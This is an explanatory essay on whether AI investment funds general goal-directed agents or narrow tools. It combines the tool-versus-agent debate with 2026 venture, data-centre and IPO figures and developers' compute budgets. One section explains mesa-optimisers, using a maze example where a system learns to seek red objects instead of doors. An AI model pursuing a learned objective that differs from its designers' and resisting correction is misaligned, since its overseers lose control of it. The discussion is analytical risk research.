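# Where AI investment goes: general goal-directed agents or narrower systems

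## The question and the terms it needs

Investors and companies fund very different kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Some money goes to software that does one job, such as predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Some goes to programs that take a written instruction and work on it for hours, opening files and running code. Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe concern systems of broad ability that pursue goals on their own, so people who disagree about the danger often also disagree about which kind of AI to fund.

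One side of the dispute holds that investors pay for bounded products. It argues that firms want an invoice reader or a warehouse robot, that nobody earns a return on a machine with open-ended goals of its own, and that developers will therefore build few dangerous systems. The other side holds that the largest sums go to general systems, that developers are turning those systems into agents, and that general agents are the dangerous kind.

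Both sides rely on words that people use loosely. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers test agents and found that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI applies the word to systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user. Anthropic applies it to systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of software tools. A program that calls an outside tool and a program that pursues an objective over many steps can both be called agents, so a headline figure for "spending on agents" may cover either.

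### Narrow and general, tool and agent

A narrow system is an AI system built for one task or field. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks; the large language models behind chatbots are the main example. These terms describe the range of things a system can do, which is separate from whether it acts on its own. A tool gives an answer or a recommendation and leaves each action to a person. An agent is given a goal, then chooses and carries out a series of actions toward it with little supervision.

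The contrast between tool and agent entered the debate about AI risk through *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky, who wrote as co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute's claims were poorly argued. One of his objections was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. A reader reposted this objection separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

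Karnofsky described the two designs as sets of instructions that both begin by calculating, from a body of data D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. The tool then shows A to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He believed that programmers could separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software. He concluded that the tool should be the default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

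Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that showing someone a plan is riskier than it sounds. Suppose a planning system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. No human can verify the folding unaided, so whoever approves the plan takes it on trust. If the designers respond by rewarding plans that people find understandable, the system then selects its outputs partly for their effect on someone's beliefs. Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without asking anyone, because getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

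Yudkowsky seems to have won the argument about what software does, but the result on safety is less clear. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he did not entirely deny that tools might be safer. A weaker version of Karnofsky's claim also survives, which is that a person who must approve each step can refuse, though this safeguard is only as good as the person's understanding of the plan. Forum readers returned to the argument eleven years later in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023). One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought developers were already turning the new models into agents, as the essayist Gwern had predicted on economic grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

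### Optimised and optimising

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score best on some objective. This definition follows *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which also requires the system to represent the objective explicitly and internally.

Modern AI systems are, almost by definition, produced by optimisation. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. But the finished model isn't necessarily an optimiser itself. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Image classifiers are generally similar. Training reduces their error, but they need not compare plans to label a photograph.

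Some trained systems may still search. A neural network could learn to predict the results of several plans and pick the one that leads to a particular outcome, because doing so earned a good score in training. One optimiser (the training algorithm) would then have produced another (the network). Hubinger and colleagues call the network a "mesa-optimiser", and they worry that programmers choose the training objective but do not directly choose the network's own objective.

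"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a maze to show how a system's ability can carry over to a new setting when the intended goal doesn't. The system earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in every training maze, so training cannot tell them apart. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the system may navigate skillfully to the red objects.

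The definition is hard to apply in practice because it concerns internal structure, which an observer cannot determine from behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues also leave open whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead uses a behavioural definition, under which a system shows agency when it keeps steering toward a target despite obstacles, as a chess program moves toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Customers pay for behaviour, and testers can record it, but internal structure matters for guessing how the system will behave in untested conditions.

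Optimisers are common, and most do no harm. Route-planning software, which Karnofsky held up as the ideal tool, is an optimiser under the definition above because it searches through routes and scores them. An optimiser is dangerous only if it is capable and wide-ranging, its objective differs from what people want, and it pursues that objective even when people try to limit or correct it. A weak system with a bad objective is a nuisance, and operators can fix a strong one if it stops when they intervene.

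### Three separate scales

Researchers who classify AI systems tend to separate generality, autonomy and the relentless search for better plans. Other discussions do not distinguish them, probably because the systems that people fear most would have all three. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it, rates performance separately from generality, so a narrow system can be superhuman, and grades autonomy as a further dimension. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) to profile the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Waymo robotaxi, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 and the model Claude 3.5 with access to software tools.

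Three scales are the most useful for describing where AI investment goes. Generality is the variety of tasks a system can perform. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving the steps. Open-ended optimisation combines how hard a system searches for high-scoring plans with how few limits there are on the plans it considers. A chess program searches very hard, but only among legal moves, so it ranks low on this scale. The placements below are rough judgements about typical systems, and individual products vary.

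| System | Generality | Autonomy | Open-ended optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Very low: one scientific problem | Very low: it returns a structure and a scientist decides what to do next | Very low: its output is a prediction, with no plan of action |
| Robotaxi | Low: driving, within an approved area | High: it drives with nobody at the wheel | Low: it plans manoeuvres for one trip under traffic rules |
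| Trading algorithm | Low: buying and selling in chosen markets | High: it places orders too fast for human review | Low to medium: it may search hard for profit, among a fixed set of orders |
| Chatbot | High: questions on almost any subject | Low: it replies and then waits | Low as used, though what happens inside the model is uncertain |
| Coding agent | Medium to high: most kinds of software work | Medium to high: it edits files and runs programs between instructions | Medium: it tries different changes until the tests pass, and code can do many things |
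| Automated AI researcher | High: it would propose, run and interpret experiments | Very high: people would set the aim and review results | High: the methods, and perhaps the sub-goals, would be its own to choose |

The robotaxi and the chatbot are opposites in both breadth and autonomy. The robotaxi can only drive, but it acts alone in the physical world, while the chatbot can discuss nearly anything but does nothing until someone types. "Narrow" does not mean the same as "tool", because the trading algorithm is as narrow as the protein predictor on most counts yet acts with less supervision than any chatbot.

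Spending on AI is hard to sort into safe and unsafe categories because a developer can build a chatbot and a coding agent on the same general-purpose model. For the agent, the developer adds a way to run code and a loop that lets it continue without a new instruction. Money spent on training the model therefore pays for both a tool (the chatbot) and an agent.

The scales are logically separate, but systems may not move along them independently. Long, varied work may favour systems that search for plans, in which case systems that become more general and autonomous would tend to move up the optimisation scale too. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces learned optimisers were very poorly understood. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with a mind-like design.

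### The case that narrow systems carry little risk

Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the sceptical view in an economist's terms. The starting point is expected utility theory, which describes a rational decision-maker as one who attaches a value and a probability to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average value. If L stands for an option (economists call it a lottery, because its result is uncertain) and U for the value placed on results, the choice is

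L* = arg max E[U(L)].

Naudé argues that AI systems designed this way operate in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, which are restricted problems where someone can specify the outcomes and their probabilities in advance. In Naudé's view, narrow AI produces very clever and focused agents in very simple situations, which minimizes existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Naudé grants that safety problems still remain.

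The same paper contains a formula for what might go wrong. A decision can impose costs C on people who take no part in it, and a decision-maker who counted them would instead choose

L* = arg max E[U(L) − C(L)].

A system that maximises the first expression and ignores C does harm whenever the two diverge. In a small world, the system's limited options also limit the harm it can do. For example, a bad chess move can only lose a game.

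The argument is sound for systems that stay in small worlds, meaning worlds whose possible outcomes have been listed. A robotaxi company works hard to keep its product in such a world. It is much less obvious that a general-purpose model with access to the internet and a programming environment operates in one. Naudé also makes no claim about where investment goes. The argument supports the reassuring side of the dispute only if the money buys small-world systems, which requires separate evidence.

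Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Grey and Segerie describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug discovery model for toxicity instead of therapeutic benefit. Within six hours, it produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some of them deadlier than known chemical weapons. The danger in this case comes from a person with bad intentions, and someone would still have to make the substance. The experiment is a reason to regulate narrow systems, but it is not evidence that they will pursue goals of their own.

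### Four links and their product

The worried side of the dispute depends on a chain of inference with four links:

1. Most of the money goes to general systems.
2. Developers make those general systems into agents.
3. Some of those agents are dangerous optimisers.
4. More money makes dangerous agents likelier, or brings them sooner.

Each can be plausible while the whole is doubtful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives the claim about where money goes a probability of 0.9. Granting that, they put 0.8 on developers turning general systems into agents. Granting both, they put 0.3 on some of those agents being dangerous optimisers, and granting all of that, 0.7 on extra money making a difference. The probability of the full chain is the product:

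0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15.

The result is about 15%, half the figure for the weakest claim, although this person thinks three of the four claims are likely. Someone who put each claim at 0.8 would arrive at only 41%.

The arithmetic also shows which disagreements matter most. Becoming certain that money goes to general systems would raise the total from 15% to about 17%. Doubling the probability that some agents are dangerous optimisers, from 0.3 to 0.6, would double the total to 30%. Disputes usually begin with where the money goes, but on these made-up numbers, learning more about the nature of the agents could change the total much more. Someone who put the probability that money goes to general systems at 0.5 would have more to learn from AI companies' financial accounts.

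Multiplying in this way can mislead. Each figure should be the probability of that link given that the earlier links hold, and people who forget this will count the same doubt several times and get a total that is too low. The claim about extra money also differs in kind from the others. Without it, the product is about 0.22, which is the chance on these numbers that dangerous agents emerge by this route at all. Including it lowers the product to 0.15, because the agents might have arrived at much the same time on a smaller budget. A low total doesn't prove safety either, because the chain describes only one route to harm. A government laboratory, for example, might build a dangerous agent without market funding.

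The reassuring side has to infer the number of dangerous systems from the share of money that goes to narrow products, and that share is a poor guide. If narrow tools took 95% of a trillion dollars, general agents would still receive $50 billion. Whether that is enough to build a dangerous agent depends on what one costs, not on the share that went to narrow tools.

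## Where investors' money goes

There is no standard figure for money spent on general AI. This makes it hard to check the claim that most of the money goes to general systems, although it looks like the easiest of the four links to check because investors and companies publish a great deal about what they spend. Data firms count investments by company, and companies report what they pay for buildings and chips. The general share has to be estimated from these figures, which were collected for other purposes, and the result depends a good deal on the method.

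### Three ways to sort an AI dollar

Analysts can classify AI investment by who receives the money, what it buys or what the finished system does. For example, when an investor buys new shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the money goes to a maker of general-purpose models. Anthropic probably spends it largely on computing, since computing and related infrastructure cost the company almost $9 billion between January and June 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The resulting model may help a bank's programmers repair a payments system. The same investment could therefore be classified as general AI, hardware or business software.

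How an AI system is used matters most for risk, but investors rarely know this use when they pay, because a developer can sell one model as both a chatbot and a coding agent. Most published figures therefore group investment by recipient, and even those categories can mislead. Struta (2025), writing for the data company S&P Global, reported that investors put $73.6 billion into generative AI "application startups" in the first three quarters of 2025. The category included OpenAI and Anthropic, so a reader who took "application" to mean "bounded product" would wrongly count billions of dollars as investment in narrower systems.

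### Why the totals mislead

The same money can also enter the totals several times. An investor pays a developer, the developer pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys chips. A venture database records the investor's payment. The cloud company books the developer's payment as revenue, and the chip maker books the cloud company's payment as revenue too. If each company passes on a fraction f of what it receives, someone who adds up the three payments will find that one new dollar has become

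1 + f + f².

If f is 0.7, an invented figure, the total is $2.19. Published accounts don't allow an exact correction, because cloud companies often build before the customer pays and may borrow to do it. It is safer to count money at only one point in the chain, such as payments from investors to developers.

Double counting is harder to correct for when suppliers fund their own customers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025). Some of Microsoft's investment can therefore return to it as Azure sales, and some can reach Nvidia when Microsoft buys chips.

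The spending is still real. Anthropic gets computing capacity, and it promised to spend twice as much as the two suppliers promised to invest, so at least half the money must come from elsewhere. But a supplier that gains a large customer may accept a share price that an investor with nothing to sell Anthropic would refuse, so its investment is weaker evidence that outsiders expect a return from general AI. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) mentioned such circular financing among the reasons some people fear a bubble.

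Reporters also treat spending commitments as money already spent. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) compared OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of cloud commitments with its projected 2025 revenue of $20 billion. The commitments equalled 70 years of revenue at that rate, so OpenAI could only meet them by growing enormously or raising much more capital. Including the $1.4 trillion in total AI spending would count money OpenAI had not paid and might never pay.

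Funding rounds can also include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026), a report by a data firm and the American venture capital trade association, warned that companies often take the largest rounds in instalments or include earlier commitments in them. It noted that investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter of 2026. *AIming high* (2026), by the data firm CB Insights, listed the quarter's Anthropic money as three rounds of $50 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion. The two smaller rounds add up to the same $15 billion, so the two reports were probably describing the same money in different ways.

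The label "AI" is also broad. PitchBook tagged 13 of the 15 large private companies in a table of likely stock market candidates as "AI & ML" (ML stands for machine learning). The 13 included OpenAI and Anthropic, but also the payments company Stripe, the note-taking software maker Notion and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. These firms may well use machine learning, but an investor in Stripe is mostly paying for a payments business. If AI investment totals are based on this tag, they include ordinary software companies and understate the share going to developers of general models.

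### Venture funding in 2026

Venture capitalists buy shares in private companies, usually young ones. CB Insights counted $698.3 billion of venture investment worldwide from January to September 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. AI companies received $495.5 billion, or 71%. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, which together made up 33% of all venture investment and 46% of the investment in AI.

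CB Insights' own quarterly figures roughly match the AI total. *AIming high* gave $237.6 billion for the first quarter and $149.5 billion for the second, and Kommersant gave $103.3 billion for the third. These add up to $490.4 billion, about $5 billion less than the total, probably because CB Insights revised the earlier quarters as it learned of more deals.

The general category also includes companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in the first quarter, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), and the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised $7.5 billion in the second, according to CB Insights. In the third quarter, Safe Superintelligence, a research company with no product, raised $5 billion and the French developer Mistral raised $3.5 billion, according to Kommersant. China's Moonshot AI also raised $3.5 billion, the Greek site newmoney reported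 in *KPMG* (2026). Together with OpenAI and Anthropic, these five companies raised $266.5 billion, or 54% of CB Insights' AI total.

That sum combines figures from more than one database, so it could be off by a few percentage points. It also leaves out smaller developers of general models, so the true share is probably higher. Judging by venture capital, most of the money goes to general systems, but by a smaller margin than headlines about giant rounds suggest. The rest includes money for data centre operators, databases, robots and many applications.

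The first quarter looked much more lopsided. Crunchbase, another data firm, counted $242 billion for AI, 80% of all venture funding, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Crunchbase numbers actually show*. Four companies received $188 billion of it, or 78%: OpenAI $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and Waymo $16 billion. Crunchbase includes Waymo because AI drives its cars, but robotaxis are narrow systems. The three general developers received 71% of the AI total if Waymo is counted in it as a narrow developer, and 76% if Waymo is left out.

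The period an analyst measures makes a bigger difference. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo took 83% of a record $189 billion in venture funding in February alone. By the third quarter, when OpenAI raised only $10 billion, AI's share of all venture funding had fallen to 64%, or $102 billion of $159 billion, according to Crunchbase figures cited in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

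The trend over several years is steeper than these swings. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, put AI's share at about 27% in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That share rose to 53% in 2025 and 77% in the first half of 2026, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026).

### Why the data firms disagree

Totals for the same nine months vary widely. Crunchbase put the worldwide total at $679 billion, according to National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026), while KPMG put it at $728.3 billion, according to newmoney. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gave PitchBook's figure for the United States as $515.8 billion, with 82.7% going to AI. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) also used PitchBook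 data on the United States but gave $187.25 billion.

| Count | What it covers | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Venture investment worldwide | $728.3 billion |
| CB Insights | Venture investment worldwide | $698.3 billion |
| Crunchbase | Venture investment worldwide | $679 billion |
| PitchBook, all rounds | Venture investment in the United States | $515.8 billion |
| PitchBook, seed to Series E | Earlier rounds in the United States | $187.25 billion |

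The two American figures differ because the smaller one covers only seed to Series E. Companies sell shares in a sequence of rounds, called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. Leaving out the rounds after Series E removes nearly two-thirds of the money, and giant rounds by mature companies presumably account for most of what is removed. A count of money for general AI that left out those giant rounds would miss most of that money, though an article about how start-ups are faring might reasonably omit them.

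The firms that count venture capital worldwide seem to define it differently. Kommersant's list of the largest European fundraisings in CB Insights' third-quarter data, for example, includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club. Some firms may also date a deal by its announcement and others by its completion, and they may treat money from large corporations differently.

CB Insights and Crunchbase agree much more closely on AI investment than on other investment. For the third quarter, CB Insights counted $187.2 billion across all companies, about 18% more than Crunchbase's $159 billion, but their AI totals were almost identical, at $103.3 billion and $102 billion. AI's share was therefore 55% in CB Insights' data and 64% in Crunchbase's. The dollar amounts are more reliable than the percentages, and a difference between two firms' percentages may not reflect any difference in AI investment.

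### Share of dollars and share of deals

AI's share of venture investment is much smaller when measured by deals instead of money, because a deal counts once whether it is worth $1 million or $100 billion. CB Insights (2025) reported that AI companies took 51% of venture funding but only 22% of deals in the first nine months of 2025. For the whole of 2025, PitchBook put AI at more than half the money and nearly a third of the deals, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Kommersant's figures for the first nine months of 2026 imply 71% of the money and 35% of the deals (about 8,200 out of 23,500). The number of AI deals fell by about a fifth over the year, while the money nearly tripled.

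Funding is even more concentrated within AI. CB Insights found that rounds of $100 million or more made up 6% of AI deals in the second quarter of 2026 but 89% of the dollars. The other 94% of deals raised about $17 billion in total. PitchBook found the same pattern across all American venture capital, where the share of money going to rounds below $100 million fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026.

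Most of the small deals are probably for applications (products for a particular job or industry), though none of these counts lists them separately. A small round can be enough, PitchBook explained, because founders can build on an existing general-purpose model without training their own. In Rzeczpospolita, Dominik Laskowski said capital was shifting toward companies that make money from AI in specific processes. He co-founded a start-up that automates accounting and other routine work, so he has an interest in this being true, but the deal counts are consistent with it.

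The same database therefore offers support for both sides of the dispute. Most of the companies that investors back plausibly make bounded products, but most of the dollars go to general AI. The dollars deserve more weight in judging whether dangerous systems will get built, because training a leading general model takes more money than a typical start-up ever raises.

An application is also often a poor example of a narrow system. A company may sell an invoice reader that runs on a general model, so part of its funding goes to the model's developer as fees. Other small companies may make narrow products, but the demand for them comes from customers who are installing agents. Help Net Security reported that AI security made up more than a third of early-stage cybersecurity deals in the third quarter, and that most of those start-ups were working on ways to secure AI agents.

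### Data centres and capital expenditure

The big technology companies also spend their own money, in amounts that rival the entire venture market. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported by Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In July, Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Most of the four companies' capital expenditure now goes on data centres and chips, but some is unrelated to AI, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses.

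The $725 billion should not simply be added to the general side, where it would far outweigh the $266.5 billion of venture money, because data centres can run both general and narrower systems. Their processors do the matrix arithmetic on which nearly all neural networks depend, and they do it equally well for a protein predictor, an advertising system or a coding agent. Operators can also switch many of the same chips between training models and inference (running finished models for users), so a company that builds a data centre in 2026 need not decide what will run there in 2029.

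The same machines can run general or narrow models, but in practice their owners are not entirely neutral between the two. Training a leading general model requires expensive networking that lets very large numbers of chips work as one computer, and few narrow models need it. A company that pays for such a facility is probably betting on general models. Long contracts, such as Anthropic's promise to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, also tie up capacity. If the general-model developers failed, though, the owners could rent the machines to someone else, probably at a loss.

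Some venture money is also hard to classify as general or narrow. *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reports that KPMG's third-quarter review described AI investment spreading from models into computing capacity, data centres, chips and energy. The data centre company Crusoe raised $3.9 billion in that quarter, more than Mistral. Unless data centre owners publish whose programs use their machines, the most defensible approach is to report infrastructure separately and leave it out of the comparison between general and narrow systems.

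### The stock offerings of SpaceX and Anthropic

In 2026 two owners of general models also raised money through initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares on a stock exchange. Venture totals leave these sales out. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June in what was then the largest IPO in history (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). SpaceX had acquired xAI earlier in the year through a merger that PitchBook valued at $250 billion, and it had also announced a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding software.

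SpaceX is a poor measure of investors' interest in AI, because its shareholders also bought rockets and a satellite internet business. The $250 billion is a price for xAI, not money it received to spend. It is about 15% of PitchBook's $1.7 trillion valuation of the IPO. Applying that share to the $75 billion in proceeds would assign about $11 billion to AI, but this is only a rough estimate, and SpaceX can spend the money as it likes.

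Anthropic's offering is much clearer evidence. The company priced its shares on 18 November 2026 at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Khaleej Times reported that the public sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic was also selling $26 billion of shares privately to chosen buyers at the same price, which brought the total to $107.3 billion. The offering was larger than all AI venture investment worldwide in the third quarter.

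Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million of the shares, according to WGCU, so at $83 each, about $1.9 billion went to them rather than to the company. WGCU also named Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies in the private placement. All three sell computing capacity or chips, so some of the $26 billion may return to them as sales. Excluding the private placement and the founders' shares, the public offering raised roughly $79 billion before bankers' fees.

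Khaleej Times put Anthropic's valuation at the offer price at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, and about $1.1 trillion without them. These figures are the value of the company, not the money it received. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, which increased the wealth of existing shareholders but gave Anthropic no more money to spend. Investors paid these prices after weeks of falling AI stocks. They had also received an unusual warning in Anthropic's prospectus, which, according to The Paypers, listed among its risks that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it. OpenAI expects to be ready for its own listing by 2027.

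### Companies funded before they have products

All of these investments could reflect demand for ordinary products, since Anthropic and OpenAI have billions of dollars in revenue. A few companies offer a clearer test of whether investors will fund an ambition, because they have raised money with little or nothing to sell to customers.

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024. In their founding statement, they named a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) as the company's only goal and product, and they promised to avoid the distraction of shorter product cycles. The company raised $5 billion in a single round in the third quarter of 2026, tying with the data software company Databricks for the largest round on Crunchbase's list.

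Project Prometheus, backed by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, is harder to classify as general or narrow. It raised $12 billion in the second quarter at a valuation of $41 billion, and CB Insights labels it "physical AI". When it launched, the press reported its interest in engineering and manufacturing across several industries, a scope much broader than driving a taxi but narrower than everything a person can do.

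Safe Superintelligence's round was about 1% of AI venture funding for the nine months, and the two companies together raised less than 4%. Two companies are too few to show where most of the money goes. But some investors have evidently put billions into general capability without a bounded product attached, which counts against the strong form of the sceptical argument, that nobody would.

It is less clear what these investors are paying for. "Superintelligence" refers to a level of ability, so the finished system might act on its own or only answer questions. Safe Superintelligence also presents safety as part of its goal, but outsiders have little information about how it will pursue either safety or superintelligence. Investors may simply hope for another Anthropic, which WGCU described as a breakaway group of researchers who raised hundreds of millions of dollars soon after starting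 in 2021. Anthropic did not launch Claude until early 2023.

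## What the leading developers spend it on

Developers of general-purpose models divide their computing between serving customers and building new models. That split matters for the second link in the chain, that developers turn general systems into agents, because research and training determine what the next systems can do.

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate this balance from leaked documents. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus is the fullest account so far of how a leading developer spends its money. Anthropic amended it on 2 November to add results for July to September.

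### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on compute (computing capacity) and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Most of the company's compute goes to research and development, according to Shane Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware.

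| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) | Anthropic's |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) | Downing's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) | Downing's estimate |

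The last row matches the total minus the two rows above it. Downing used the highest plausible cost for free access, so the remainder is a minimum. His percentages for serving are also upper limits, presumably because the cost of revenue figure he took from the accounts includes some expenses other than compute. Two-thirds is therefore a cautious estimate of the share that went to training, research and internal use.

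That category is broader than research because it includes "internal use", when Anthropic's own staff run Claude. This could mean an engineer testing a new training method or an accountant tidying a spreadsheet. Spending in the category grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. On Downing's estimates, the category accounted for roughly 70% of the extra $6.6 billion.

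Anthropic used computing for research while it was short of capacity. "We have consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment," the company wrote in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, adding that customers wanted more than it could supply. It could probably have sold some of the computing it used for research, and a firm that cared only about this year's sales would have moved more of its chips to customers. Anthropic's motive could still be purely commercial, since a developer that stops improving its models may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In that case, Anthropic is funding more capable general systems for commercial reasons.

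The split may have shifted since June. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this included $5.0 billion of capacity under short-term commitments, which cost much more than capacity ordered years ahead. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds its supply. Customers may therefore have accounted for a larger share of the third-quarter bill.

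Investors' money has so far paid for little of this spending. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Its revenue over the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, which nearly covered its operating expenses of $34.5 billion, including research. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of those expenses.

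The capital will matter more from now on, because Anthropic has signed contracts for about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due within a year of September, around 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. The contracts don't specify how much capacity will be used to train models and how much to serve customers. Anthropic pools all its chips and assigns them wherever it considers them most productive.

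### OpenAI and other developers

The best comparison is an estimate for OpenAI by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. That brought research and training to about $5 billion, or 74% of all compute spending. Assuming three years instead would raise the share only to 77%.

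Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion paid for final training runs, meaning the runs that directly produced released models. The largest was for GPT-4.5. The cost of such a run is

number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour.

Epoch AI's likely ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 an hour. Taking 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 as an example from within those ranges gives

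60,000 × (120 × 24) × $2 ≈ $346 million.

The final training runs for all the models in the estimate cost about $500 million in total, or about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending for the year. Another 26% went to inference, and the remaining two-thirds went to smaller experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

These figures are rough because the documents use projections for the last quarter of 2024 and presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. If Epoch AI could add that spending, the share for research and training would fall.

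Anthropic's prospectus gives some reason to trust estimates of this kind. Before it was published, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, for a total of $6.8 billion. The prospectus put compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), so the estimate was about 7% too low. Epoch AI's estimate of total expenses was much less accurate, at $9.7 billion compared with the $12.65 billion of operating expenses in the prospectus.

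Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI's tabulation of those accounts shows the same tilt toward research and training.

| Developer and period | Research and training compute | Compute for serving users | Research and training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 74% |
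| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

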